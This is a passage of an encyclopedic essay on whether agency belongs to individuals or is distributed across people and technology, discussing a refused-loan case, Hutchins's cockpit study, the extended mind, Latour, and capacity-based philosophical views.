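# Individual and distributed human agency: who decides when people act with technology

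## What the dispute is about

Human agency is people's capacity to act, rather than merely cause things to happen. Philosophers, social theorists and lawyers disagree about where that capacity lies when people act with technology, as they now do in most activities. Some hold that individual agency is a myth that law preserves, while others hold that law must protect individual agency.

The dispute matters in practice because law and everyday morality attribute decisions to individual people. For example, a person who signs a contract is answerable for it if it goes wrong. If nobody ever decides alone, these practices rest on a false assumption, though possibly a useful one. If people do decide for themselves, and automated systems are now making some of those decisions instead, the practices may need stronger defences than they have.

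Since before computers existed, sociologists have debated how far people's choices are their own and how far class, custom and upbringing account for them, a problem they call structure and agency. Vorhölter (2024) recounts in *Agency*, an encyclopedia entry on the anthropological side of the debate, that Max Weber credited humans with conscious, rational decision-making, while Émile Durkheim held that a collective consciousness shapes what individuals choose. Anthony Giddens later treated structure and agency as inseparable, since people recreate society in every encounter. Technology adds another possible explanation for part of what people do, alongside class and custom.

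### Agency, control and autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that one thing can count as acting on another whenever it causes a change in it. In this very broad sense, rain acts on a roof, and agency is almost everywhere. Philosophers usually mean something much narrower, the performance of intentional actions, which people typically perform for reasons. Anthropologists often prefer Laura Ahearn's phrase "socio-culturally mediated capacity to act", which Vorhölter adopts and which includes the social setting in the definition. Much of the dispute over technology is about which of these meanings a writer has in mind. A credit-scoring program has agency if making a difference is enough, but saying so needs further argument if agency requires acting for reasons. The definition at the top of this section describes agency as the capacity to act, as opposed to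 merely being a cause. It leaves open what more agency requires, because that is part of what the two sides dispute.

Individual agency belongs to a single person, who acts for reasons and can answer for the act, while distributed agency is spread across an arrangement of people and technologies, with no single member holding all of it. Enfield (2017), in *Distributed Agency*, a collection edited with Paul Kockelman, divides agency into four parts: intentionality, causality, flexibility (the room to do otherwise) and accountability. When one person does something simple alone, that person has all four. In other cases, the parts can belong to different people, and some perhaps to things.

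A socio-technical system consists of people, rules, organisations and technologies that produce results only by working together. Examples include a hospital pharmacy and a bank's lending department. Hardly anyone denies that such systems exist or that they matter. The dispute is about whether the system itself acts or is only the setting in which people act.

In this dispute, control is the power to change what is decided by choosing differently. Research on human-computer interaction often defines control differently. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of that literature, defines agency as the intentional initiation of an action and control as the operational means of carrying it out, and notes that writers often conflate the two. A person who works every slider on a screen has control by that definition, but in the sense used in this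 dispute she has it only if a different choice by her would change the decision.

In philosophy, autonomy is governing oneself by values and reasons that one can endorse as one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) adds that these reasons must not be the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. In robotics, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) explains, autonomy is broadly the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. A robot vacuum cleaner can do that without governing itself by any values, so the growing autonomy of machines in this sense does not by itself show that they are becoming self-governing in the philosophical sense.

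A person can have agency, control or autonomy without having all three. For example, a courier's scheduling app might offer her two shifts, Friday evening or Sunday morning. She picks Sunday because she wants to eat with her children on Friday. She exercises agency because she acts for a reason and could say what it was. She controls which of the two shifts she works, but not which shifts the app offers. The company that configured the app chose those, and it may have left out the one she would have liked best. Whether she is autonomous depends on how far her working life as a whole follows from what she values.

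In Pew Research Center's *Closing thoughts on human agency* (2023), Peter Levine, a professor of citizenship at Tufts University, similarly distinguishes the ability to choose among available options, as in a supermarket, from the ability to build a coherent life on one's own principles. He adds a third ability, that of groups to deliberate and then carry out what they decide. He expects AI to accommodate choosing among options, which is good for sales, but suspects that AI controlled mostly by corporations and governments will hinder people from building a coherent life. The courier could therefore get more choices every year and still have less say in how she lives.

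A person can have either control or autonomy without the other. A patient who asks a doctor she trusts to set her dose gives up control over it, but she remains autonomous if handing over such decisions fits the way she wants to live. A gambler who could walk away from the table, and wishes he were the kind of man who did, has control over his bet but lacks autonomy in placing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* compares someone in roughly his position to a political leader who holds office but has no real power to make decisions.

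People can exercise agency without seeking independence. Vorhölter describes the anthropologist Saba Mahmood's work on a women's piety movement in Egypt. Its members entered religious spaces that men had long kept almost to themselves, but they did so in the name of principles that prescribed women's subordination. Mahmood concluded that researchers must analyze the capacity to act separately from the idea of an autonomous will. The women acted as moral and political agents, but whether they were also autonomous depends on whether autonomy requires distance from the tradition that formed a person's values or only sincere endorsement of those values.

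### Description, forecast and norm

Much of the debate runs together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

The descriptive question is whether action comes from single persons or from arrangements of people and things. Hanson (2004) gave an early version of the distributed answer in *The New Superorganic*. He argued that, with AI at work in many parts of social life, the human individual could no longer count as the ultimate unit of social action, and he used the automation of legal practice as his case study.

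The forecasting question is whether people will keep control as AI spreads. In *The Future of Human Agency*, Anderson and Rainie (2023) asked several hundred experts whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed to let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives.

The normative question is what deserves protection, and for whose sake. David Krieger, who directs an institute for communication and leadership in Lucerne and was one of Anderson and Rainie's respondents, answered all three questions in a few lines. He called individual agency a myth, expected this to become more obvious with time, and faulted humanism for trying to enshrine the myth in law. A reader can accept any of these claims and reject the rest.

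Even if the descriptive claim is true and agency always lies with arrangements of people and technology, it does not follow that the law should stop protecting individuals. When a lending system rejects an applicant, she goes without the money, and the system loses nothing comparable. A person who holds only a small share of the agency in a large system may need legal protection more than someone in full control of her choices would. But the law's role would have to be described differently, as giving people a power rather than guarding one they have by nature.

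A legislator could accept that only persons are agents and still leave many decisions to machines because people fare better that way. Micah Altman, an information scientist at MIT, writes in the Pew Research Center's collection that algorithmic decisions often do better than complex human systems, at least in the ways that are easiest to measure. That is a reason to automate regardless of who or what can act.

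A description of agency constrains the forecast somewhat more tightly, but does not determine it. If individual agency never existed, AI cannot take it away, so anyone who accepts that premise can no longer describe the worry as a loss of individual agency, though they can still express it in other terms. J. Nathan Matias, who leads a laboratory on citizens and technology at Cornell University, told Anderson and Rainie that the issue in 2035, as in 2022, will be "which humans are in control", and whether anyone will hold them accountable for failures. People who believe agency is distributed can expect a larger share of it to go to whoever owns the systems, and people who think only persons act can expect the same shift or the reverse.

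Forecasts do not settle what should happen either. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science at the University of North Carolina, complained that the canvassing had left out the more interesting question of whether the outcome would be good for humans. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted to Anderson and Rainie that legislators would within a decade set high standards for human oversight of AI systems that affect fundamental rights. If he is right, people will still disagree about whether legislators should have set those standards. Norms can affect forecasts, though, because a law that works changes the future that forecasters were trying to predict.

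### A refused loan

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank asks a scoring company about her, and the company's model estimates how likely she is to repay. The estimate falls below the bank's threshold. A clerk reads it, signs a letter of refusal and sends it.

Apart from the clerk, the case resembles *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit information company, passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA scores a person by assigning her to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did. OQ asked the company to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its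 business partners, not SCHUFA, made the contractual decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the consumer's score is too low.

The clerk is the obvious candidate for decision-maker. She signed on purpose and for a reason, the bank's rule about low scores, and her name is on the letter. Whether she had control depends on what would have happened if she had declined to sign, which the letter does not show. If the bank lets her approve a low-scoring applicant on her own judgment, she has control even if she never uses it. If a supervisor would reverse her, or the software would not release the money, she has none. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how people interact with language models, makes the related point that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI system has produced does not by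 itself establish control over the action it carries out.

Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur and activist whom Anderson and Rainie quote, says that customer-service staff who work from scripts are "close to robots with little agency of their own". It is more exact to say they have little control. A clerk who follows a script to keep her job is still acting for a reason, whereas we don't need to attribute reasons to the script. She also lacks information. Even with full authority to overrule the score, she would have little basis for doing so because, as the CJEU noted, a bank generally does not have the information behind it. Altman expects this to become common among people who keep the final say, because they will work from summary scores and be able to flag little beyond the most obvious anomalies.

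The scoring company chose the data and the method, so it controlled how scores come out in general, though nobody there may ever have considered this applicant. The bank's managers decided to buy scores and set the threshold, probably before she applied. The model computed her score, and she might have got the loan with a different one, so the model was a cause of the refusal. The applicant filled in the form and, over the years, paid or failed to pay the bills on which the data are based. She acted each time but had no control over the refusal. In Anderson and Rainie's collection, the machine learning engineer Sean McGregor gives credit-rating agencies as one example of a wider pattern, in which the people who control automated decisions are not necessarily the people subject to them.

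Someone who holds that only persons act will look through this list for the person who could have done otherwise. If the clerk could have, she decided; if not, the managers decided in advance for a whole class of applicants, and she delivered the result. Someone who holds that agency is distributed will answer that it is a mistake to look for a single decider, and Enfield's four elements give that answer some support. The managers had the intention to avoid bad loans. The score did much to cause the outcome, and the managers and the scoring company had most of the flexibility. Accountability, at least on paper, falls on the clerk, who may have had the least room to act differently. *Agency in State Agencies* (2017), a chapter in the same collection, describes bureaucratic work as agency that alternates between individual and collective. On that reading, a process with many contributors becomes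 one person's act when the clerk signs.

Neither answer solves the applicant's problem. She can telephone the clerk, who does not know why her score was low, but the company that does know says it made no decision. Henning Schulzrinne, an internet engineer who also contributed to the Pew Research Center's collection, doubts that reaching a human being helps much when that person mainly follows an automated system's guidance. He argues that people need recourse, a way to challenge an unfair or arbitrary decision.

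## The case that agency is shared between people and technologies

The applicant who telephones the clerk assumes that somebody decided to refuse her. Several theorists would say that people, records and software produced the refusal together, and that no single person was behind it. Their claims range from the modest view that people often think with the help of objects, in ways that a study of one person's mind could not explain, to the much stronger view that no individual has ever acted.

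### How a cockpit remembers

Good evidence for the modest claim comes from aviation. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) describes what the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet, did before every landing. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist with a commercial pilot's certificate, had watched crews from the cockpit on more than 100 flights.

An airliner's wings suit fast flight and give too little lift at low speeds. As the plane slows, the crew therefore extends movable surfaces on the front and back edges of the wings, called slats and flaps, in several stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. If the pilots extend the surfaces too late, the plane may stall and lose height, and if they extend them too early, the rush of air strains the flaps. The pilots need to know these speeds, which change from flight to flight, when they are busiest.

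The pilots prepare the speeds for the approach and landing 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they have less to do. The pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from an instrument, 121,600 pounds in Hutchins's example. She turns to the card for 122,000 pounds in a booklet that usually has one card for every 2,000 pounds. The card lists eight speeds, from 227 knots with slats and flaps in to 128 knots for landing with the flaps fully out. She puts it where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and her colleague repeats them. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of their own airspeed dial, to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots.

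When the needle drops towards the 227 marker, the pilot who is flying calls for the next wing setting. The other pilot can check that the speed is right before moving a lever to the label that matches the words. Before landing, both pilots compare their markers with each other's and with the card. A separate orange marker shows the target speed for the final approach. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the pilots can see that the plane is within five knots of the target without subtracting. The designers had not planned this. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar instrument at Boeing told Hutchins that the specifications did not state how wide the base should be.

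Neither pilot has to keep the speeds in mind during the ten or fifteen minutes before they are needed. Hutchins calls the whole process the cockpit's memory because the crew creates a record inside the cockpit that stays there until they use it to organise what they do next. He objects to calling the markers a memory aid because they don't improve the pilots' own memories. Instead, the markers change the task from recalling a number and reading a scale to judging whether a needle is close to a mark. Calling the cockpit the unit that remembers means that the cards, dials and spoken words belong in any explanation of how the crew gets the speeds right, since even a complete theory of individual memory would leave out most of the process.

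Hutchins makes a strong claim about explanation but a weak one about agency, since he does not argue that the cockpit has reasons for landing or could answer for a crash. He adds that knowledge of the people still matters, though much of his interest is in how they interact with each other and with their instruments.

The refused loan is similar. The bank's managers chose a threshold in advance, much as a crew sets its markers, and clerks now apply it without reconsidering how much risk the bank should take. The bank could keep applying the policy after everyone who understood the reasons for it had left. But the two arrangements differ in what each person can check. In the cockpit, both pilots can compare the card with the weight display and one dial with the other, so two people have several chances to notice a mistake. The clerk has one number and nothing to compare it with. Spreading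 thinking across people and objects can therefore leave each person better informed or with almost no information.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the bolder claim that objects can be part of a single person's mind, though Clark believed this more strongly than Chalmers did.

Clark and Chalmers start from the computer game Tetris, in which players must fit falling shapes into gaps. According to the researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, turning a shape by 90 degrees in the mind takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the button that turns it on the screen takes about a third of that. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, before they have decided where to put it. Clark and Chalmers imagine a player whose brain implant turns shapes as fast as the button does. They ask why the button's work should not count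 as thinking if the implant's does. The difference is that the implant is inside the skull, and whether that matters is the point in dispute. They conclude that if something outside the head does what we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking. Philosophers now call this the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example extends their principle from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened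 the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked to the wrong place, even if his brain were the same.

Clark and Chalmers answer the obvious objections. Otto could lose the notebook, but Inga could get drunk, or a surgeon could tamper with her brain. Otto has to look at a page, but calling that perception of something outside his mind assumes what the critic has to prove. Only a deeper difference between the two would show that Inga alone has the belief, and they do not think there is one.

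Not every object qualifies as part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers identify four features of Otto's reliance on his notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he automatically accepts what he finds there, and he consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is there. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail several of these criteria for most people, though some files on a person's own computer might meet them.

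A chatbot that someone consults all day on her phone does better than the internet of 1998 on constancy and ease of access, but worse on past endorsement, because it composes answers she has never seen before. The criterion of automatic acceptance has the odd result that a user brings the chatbot closer to being part of her mind by believing whatever it produces, and keeps it outside by checking every answer. Otto has good reason to trust his notebook because he wrote it, whereas someone who trusts a chatbot just as readily is deferring to it, adopting its answer in place of her own judgment.

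In the extended mind view, a person can include resources outside the body and still be an individual who acts. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto is a combination of a living body and outside resources, but Otto still goes to 53rd Street because he wants to see the exhibition. They add that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. That would give individuals a claim to more protection, since someone who altered Otto's notebook would be altering his beliefs.

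The clerk may meet the first three of their conditions, since she consults the score for every application, gets it at once, and may accept it without question. But she never endorsed the information behind it. If the first three conditions are enough, the score is part of her own thinking and the refusal is more fully hers than it first seemed. If past endorsement is also required, she acted on someone else's judgment, but in either case someone refused the loan.

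### Guns, speed bumps and composite actors

The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that action itself is shared between people and technologies. He helped to found actor-network theory, an approach that describes people and things in the same terms, as actors that change what others do. In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), he writes that the opening part aims "to give activity back to objects". He gives a fuller version of the argument in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope*, where the first worked example is an American argument about guns.

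Latour thinks both sides of the gun control debate go wrong by starting with a person and an object whose natures are already fixed. Campaigners for gun control say that guns kill people, meaning that a gun can turn a decent citizen into a killer. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people, and that a gun only helps a killer to work faster. Suppose that a man is angry enough to hurt someone but not strong enough to do it, and he picks up a gun. He might use it merely as a tool to do what he had planned, or the gun's intended use might determine what he does. Latour considers a third outcome more common, in which the man forms a new aim. He had wanted only to injure, but with the gun in his hand he wants to kill.

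Latour says that a person holding a gun becomes a new actor, a citizen-gun. The gun changes too, because a gun in a drawer is not yet a weapon pointed at somebody. He concludes that responsibility for a killing must be shared among everything that took part.

Latour uses the word "actant" for anything that takes part in an action, because English speakers seldom call a gun an agent. An actant can be any size or kind of thing, so an analyst could replace the gunman with a social class or an unconscious motive, and the gun with a spring and a firing pin or with the gun lobby. Calling the gun an actant means that it affects what happens, whether or not it has intentions. Latour holds that intentions belong to institutions, which combine people and objects, and not to people or objects by themselves. He points out that without weapons and an army, a gunner would still be human but would not be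 a soldier.

Latour's other example is a speed bump on a university campus. He notes that the French name for it means "sleeping policeman". Drivers who heed a warning sign slow down to protect students, while those who slow down for a bump do so to protect their cars' suspension. The chancellor sees slower traffic in both cases and does not mind why. Latour calls this delegation. The engineers have passed a police officer's job to a strip of concrete, which keeps slowing traffic day and night after they have gone home.

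The bank's threshold resembles the speed bump. Managers could have told clerks to consider whether each applicant would repay. With the threshold in place, the clerk is concerned instead with getting the file through the system, and the managers need not be in the building. Like the citizen-gun, the clerk with a score aims to keep low scores off the bank's books, an aim she might never have had without the score.

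Latour also observes that people treat a device as a single thing until it breaks. Nobody thinks about the overhead projector during a lecture. When it fails, repairers gather round and people see that it has many parts, each with its own function. OQ's questions to SCHUFA similarly drew attention to the parts behind a single number.

A reader can agree with Latour up to this point and still believe that individuals act. The gunman could not have fired without the gun, and the gun may well have changed what he wanted. Latour goes further in discussing a chimpanzee that uses a sharpened stick to get a banana. He writes that the chimp plus the stick "reach" the banana, and insists on the plural verb. He concludes that action is a property of the whole association, not of humans. On the same grounds, he says that the U.S. Air Force flies and that B-52 bombers do not.

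Here the argument begins to move from the claim that action depends on tools to the claim that no individual acts. The examples show that the chimp needed the stick. To conclude that the stick helped perform the action, we need a further premise, that anything an action could not have happened without is one of its performers. Latour lets us call one participant the prime mover, but only provisionally. Philosophers who hold that only persons are agents in the full sense reject the further premise, and they can do so without denying anything in his stories about guns and speed bumps.

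### Levels and parts of agency

In *Where the action is*, the German sociologist of technology Rammert (2008) wants to credit technologies with some agency while keeping differences that Latour's approach removes. He distinguishes three levels of agency.

| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Having an effect | A cash machine and a bank employee both hand over money |
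| Contingency | Being able to act differently and choose between options | A program changes its routine when its surroundings change |
| Intentionality | Behaviour that people steer or interpret in terms of beliefs and aims | A chess player tries to win |

Each level comes in degrees, and people do not always act at the top one. Someone who hands five banknotes across a counter may do it by routine, while a cash machine checks the customer's identity and credit limit and varies the notes. Rammert says only about five percent of what people do involves reflected intentions, although he does not explain how to count this. He concedes that a chess program cannot literally intend to win, but its designers can build it as if it did. He thinks researchers should study how people use the language of intention instead of deciding beforehand what may have intentions.

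His claim is narrower than Latour's. He sees no benefit in calling a hammer or a record player an agent, because the ordinary language of mechanics describes them well enough. The term becomes useful when parts of a system can behave in more than one way, respond to their surroundings and search for information. A train's brake can be a simple lever, but it can also be part of a system that monitors conditions, starts by itself and communicates with the brakes on other wheels. By this standard, a speed bump would not qualify, and people would rarely have shared agency with machines for most of human history.

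Rammert argues that people, technology and organizations together fly an Airbus full of tourists to Tenerife. The pilot depends on a co-pilot and on controllers on the ground, and the autopilot does the flying for most of the trip. The airline chose the route and the departure time, and would not have sent the plane without enough paying passengers. Rammert does not treat these participants as equals, and an investigator can still ask what level of agency each had at a given moment.

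In the loan example, a scoring model that always produces the same score from the same data has little more than causal agency, however complicated the calculation. It would rank higher if it could look for further information or revise its own method. A clerk who is allowed to approve a low-scoring applicant has a real choice. Without that power, she may have less room to vary the result than an adaptive program would, even though she understands what she is doing and could explain it. A single ranking of people above machines, or of machines above people, would leave out these differences.

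*Agents without Agency*, a 2025 paper by Timaite and Castelle, sets out the parts of flexibility and accountability, two of Enfield's four elements of agency. Flexibility covers determining whether a behaviour happens, designing it to achieve something, and foreseeing how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to do something, and having a duty to do it. People can also expect an agent to give reasons for what it did.

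In the refused loan, these parts fall to different parties:

| Part of agency | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Determining whether the refusal happens | The clerk if she may overrule the score, and otherwise her managers |
| Designing the procedure | The managers, who set the threshold, and the scoring company, which chose the data and method |
| Foreseeing reactions | The scoring company, which can expect banks to turn down low scores, and the managers, who can expect complaints |
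| Being open to blame | The clerk, whose name is on the letter |
| Having the right to refuse | The bank |
| Having a duty | The clerk owes it to her employer to follow the rule, but it is unclear who owes the applicant an explanation |

Timaite and Castelle compare a person walking, a person driving, and a person behind the wheel of a "self-driving" car that a company designed. Flexibility and accountability vary across these cases, which is why people argue about who should answer for accidents in self-driving cars.

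Enfield and Kockelman's account allows for individual agency. When one person has all the parts of agency, as she may when she goes for a walk, the action is hers in the ordinary sense.

### Is individual agency a myth?

David Krieger draws a much stronger conclusion than any of these writers except Latour. His statement in the canvassing by Anderson and Rainie is only three paragraphs long, and its reasoning is easier to examine in numbered steps:

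1. Without technology there would be no society as we know it, so society is already socio-technical.
2. People act in partnership with technologies of all kinds, and will do so even more in future.
3. When people act in partnership with technologies, the action does not belong to any individual.
4. Individual agency is therefore a myth.
5. Humanism tries to preserve this myth and enshrine it in law.
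6. Those who design socio-technical systems should say openly that they do not start from the individual human being, so that the public can debate the issue.

Krieger states every step in some form except step 3, which the argument needs. He comes closest when he treats "partnership" and "distributed agency" as two names for the same thing.

Step 1 is hard to dispute, but it is about society as a whole. A society may depend on technology even if its members sometimes act without any. Step 2 therefore has to cover everything people do, or some individual agency would remain. Other writers offer Krieger some support. Clark and Chalmers regard language as a central means of extending thought into the world, so even someone who talks herself into a decision alone is using a resource she did not make. Latour denies that humans can exist as humans without dealings with the things that enable them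 to act.

The argument depends on step 3, which infers from people's dependence on technology that they have no individual agency. "Individual agency" could mean that a person acts without any help, or that she acts for her own reasons and can answer for what she does. Evidence of partnership counts heavily against the first idea, which few people would defend. Such evidence counts against the second only if it also shows that the partners have no reasons of their own and cannot answer for their parts. Hutchins's cockpit is about as thorough a partnership between people and technology as anyone has described, yet the individuals in it are still easy to identify. The MD-80 pilots rely on cards and markers for every speed, but one of them calls for the flaps, the other moves the lever, and either could say why.

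Krieger also predicts that automated evaluation of data will help people decide even whom to marry, what to study and which job to take. He may be right, but helping people decide is different from replacing them. If a woman asks a matching service for suggestions, rejects most of them and proposes to someone, whether she made the decision depends on what she would have done with different suggestions. Krieger wants decisions to rest on evidence instead of rank, intuition or experience, and expects automation to increase as evidence accumulates. Someone who believes firmly in individual agency could also want decisions to rest on evidence, because a person can act on evidence too.

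Step 6 has merit even for readers who reject the earlier steps. The clerk's signature on a letter suggests that she weighed up the application. A bank that followed Krieger's advice would explain that a company had scored the applicant and that her score had fallen below a threshold that managers had chosen. The applicant would learn more from that than from the signature. But if the bank added that no individual had made the decision, because no individual ever does, she would be no closer to getting it changed. Another respondent to Anderson and Rainie gave buying large items on credit as an example of a decision that will definitely be out of our control, and named the credit agency as the decision-maker. That answer gives the applicant someone to complain to without relying on a lone decider.

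### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle think the accounts so far are mistaken to treat agency as something that a person, a thing or a combination of them has. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another in social life, and that the concept of agency makes no sense apart from holding someone to account. For them, the useful question is when people start to treat something as an agent.

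Timaite and Castelle draw some of their evidence from grammar. In some languages, including Samoan, speakers mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Samoan grammar therefore sometimes lets researchers observe whom a speaker regards as the agent. Timaite and Castelle also cite an experiment by the sociologist Fabian Anicker and a colleague in which some people who had used a chatbot described it as having the qualities of an agent, and others did not. These findings show that attributions of agency vary between people and situations, but they don't prove that agency consists only of such attributions. Whether a man fired a gun is a matter of fact even if jurors disagree about it.

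Timaite and Castelle then compare Enfield and Kockelman's list with six definitions of "agent" from AI research in the 1990s. In all six, an agent determines its own behaviour and directs it towards a goal. Only one, by the researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any kind of accountability. In his definition, an agent that benefits from another's action may have to return the favour. Timaite and Castelle also find accountability missing from recent descriptions of AI models as "increasingly agentic".

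They believe that the omission suits some companies. If the public accepts that a model is an agent, its developer can blame the model when something goes wrong. They warn in particular of "agency washing", in which a company would escape liability because the law had made its AI product a legal person. They have a similar worry about actor-network theory, and take up the sociologist Monica Casper's argument that attributing agency to things can draw attention away from the people who have power over them. They identify an incentive, but their comparison of definitions cannot show how often companies act on it. Still, the warning applies to anyone who says that the model decided, including people who say so for philosophical reasons.

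Timaite and Castelle accept that a society could grant a machine a limited kind of agency if its members or its laws consistently held the machine to account. They mention that California has both given and withdrawn such permission for driverless cars. To test whether people already treat an AI system this way, they propose asking users whether they would blame it for a failure, regard it as answerable, or accept a gift from it and feel bound to give something back. A program's ability to do long and difficult work without supervision would not show that people treat it as an agent, since it could do such work without anyone thinking that it owed them an explanation.

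On this view, as on Krieger's, agency is not a private possession, but the view undermines his conclusion. If being an agent means being treated as answerable, individuals are agents wherever courts, employers and neighbours treat them as answerable. A law that holds individuals to account would then help make them agents, rather than preserve a myth. Individual agency could disappear only if people stopped holding each other to account.

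When SCHUFA said that its business partners made the decisions, it was attributing agency to them as well as describing a procedure. A bank that tells an applicant "the system declined you" is likewise attributing agency to the system. On Timaite and Castelle's account, the applicant can't refute either statement just by discovering who or what really had agency. She has to get someone to accept that the decision was theirs, or persuade a court to hold them responsible for it.

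## The case that only persons are agents in the full sense

Many philosophers think that whether something is an agent depends on what it can do, not on whether others treat it as one or how much difference it makes in practice. Philosophers call this a capacity view. On this view, an agent can act for reasons, form and revise plans, and answer for what it did. People can do all of this, while notebooks, speed bumps and credit scores can't. The bank's clerk therefore remains an agent even if she has no control over any loan, and the scoring model isn't one even if its output settles almost every case.

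### Plans and authorship

The capacity view draws heavily on Immanuel Kant, who thought of agents as rational and self-governing. A person who wants something can ask whether wanting it is a good enough reason to act. If she goes ahead, she acts on a principle, and Kant held that she should act only on principles that she could will everyone to follow. Her action is her own because she adopted the principle, whether or not she had help thinking of the action or used a tool to carry it out.

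Later philosophers have tried to explain in more detail what such an agent does. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which are usually incomplete. A review of his later collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* lists the requirements he thinks a planner must meet to reason well about what to do. She needs a special reason to abandon a plan, and she must fill in the details when the time comes. She must also be able to carry out all her plans together, and they must make sense given what she believes about the world.

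People can change their plans and still govern themselves. In an example from *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017), a student keeps to his plan of earning a law degree but switches from criminal law to tort law. Bratman thinks that people govern themselves when their choices follow from a coherent standpoint of their own, which includes their plans and their policies about how much weight to give different considerations. He does not explain such choices by imagining a little person in the student's head who makes them.

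Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-constitution*, develops Kant's idea in another direction. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* explains that, for her, to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. On her account, people make their actions their own by choosing them, rather than existing as finished selves before they act. The notice finds her account of what unifies an agent problematic.

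In an earlier essay, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard defends that unity on practical grounds. She supposes that the philosopher Derek Parfit is right that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, and argues that people still have reason to regard themselves as single agents. A person may have conflicting motives, but she has only one body to act with, so she has to settle what she will do. If Korsgaard is right, even someone who accepts that the individual is not a basic unit of nature has to make decisions as an individual.

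### The pencil and the mathematician

The best-known objection to the extended mind is that one thing can interact closely with another without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke that Andy Clark would have to say a pencil thought that two and two make four because it was coupled to a mathematician, meaning that the two interacted closely and regularly. They give the example of nerve cells, which make muscles contract but are not part of the muscles. Otto's notebook could likewise guide him all day and still be outside his mind.

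Adams and Aizawa think we have to examine a process itself to tell whether it is thinking. They propose that thinking must involve some content that does not get its meaning from social convention. A community can agree that a yellow flag means surrender, but nobody can make a group of neurons mean something by agreement. The words in Otto's notebook are more like the flag. Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so their test is only a proposal.

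Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* by replacing the pencil with a single neuron in a monkey's brain. It would be absurd to say that the neuron thinks, but it is still part of an animal that does. Clark's claim is that the right kind of coupling can make a notebook part of a larger system, such as a human agent, not that it gives the notebook a mind of its own. He adds that a moral agent may need to be able to reason about the good of others, but nobody would require this of every part of that agent. *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), a blog post from the other side of the debate, answers that coupling may show whom a thing belongs to without showing what kind of thing it is, so the notebook could be fully Otto's and still be only a tool.

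A third position gives more weight to answerability. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher (a different Adams from the critic of the pencil) reject the charge that Clark's argument is a fallacy. But they hold that thinking spreads across a coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its words or symbols mean. Otto arguably passes this test, because he would correct the entry if he found the museum somewhere else. The bank and the scoring company together probably fail it, because the company says it made no decision and the bank can't explain the score.

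Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is out of date. They took the fact that electronic devices of their time could not process language, recognise faces in varied conditions or drive cars as a sign that brains process information differently. AI systems now do all three. They may do so very differently from brains, but the earlier devices' failure at these tasks is no longer evidence of that.

The objection is also weaker against the idea of shared agency than its fame suggests. Clark already thinks that Otto is the one who acts, so the two sides disagree about whether his notebook is part of him. The objection is stronger against Latour's claim about the chimpanzee's stick. If close interaction does not make a thing part of a thinker, it is hard to see why it should make a thing one of the performers of an action.

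### Who speaks for the scallops?

Sociologists raised a different objection, about how anyone knows what things do. Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, studied a controversy over the decline of scallops in St Brieuc Bay, Brittany. Marine biologists hoped scallop larvae would attach to collectors placed in the water. Callon described the biologists, fishermen and larvae in the same terms, as parties whose cooperation the project needed and might not get. He called this commitment generalised symmetry. Latour similarly described a mechanical door closer as an actor that takes over a porter's work and makes people adapt to its speed.

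Collins and Yearley (1992), in *Epistemological chicken*, object that treating things as actors hides the human accounts behind them. Callon could not ask the scallop larvae whether they had cooperated, so he relied on what people reported about them, and marine biologists are the people with the skill to find out. A sociologist who describes the scallops' actions directly is in effect repeating the biologists' account without saying that it is theirs. Sociologists of science had spent years showing how researchers argue their way to such accounts, and Collins and Yearley thought that Callon and Latour were giving up this work.

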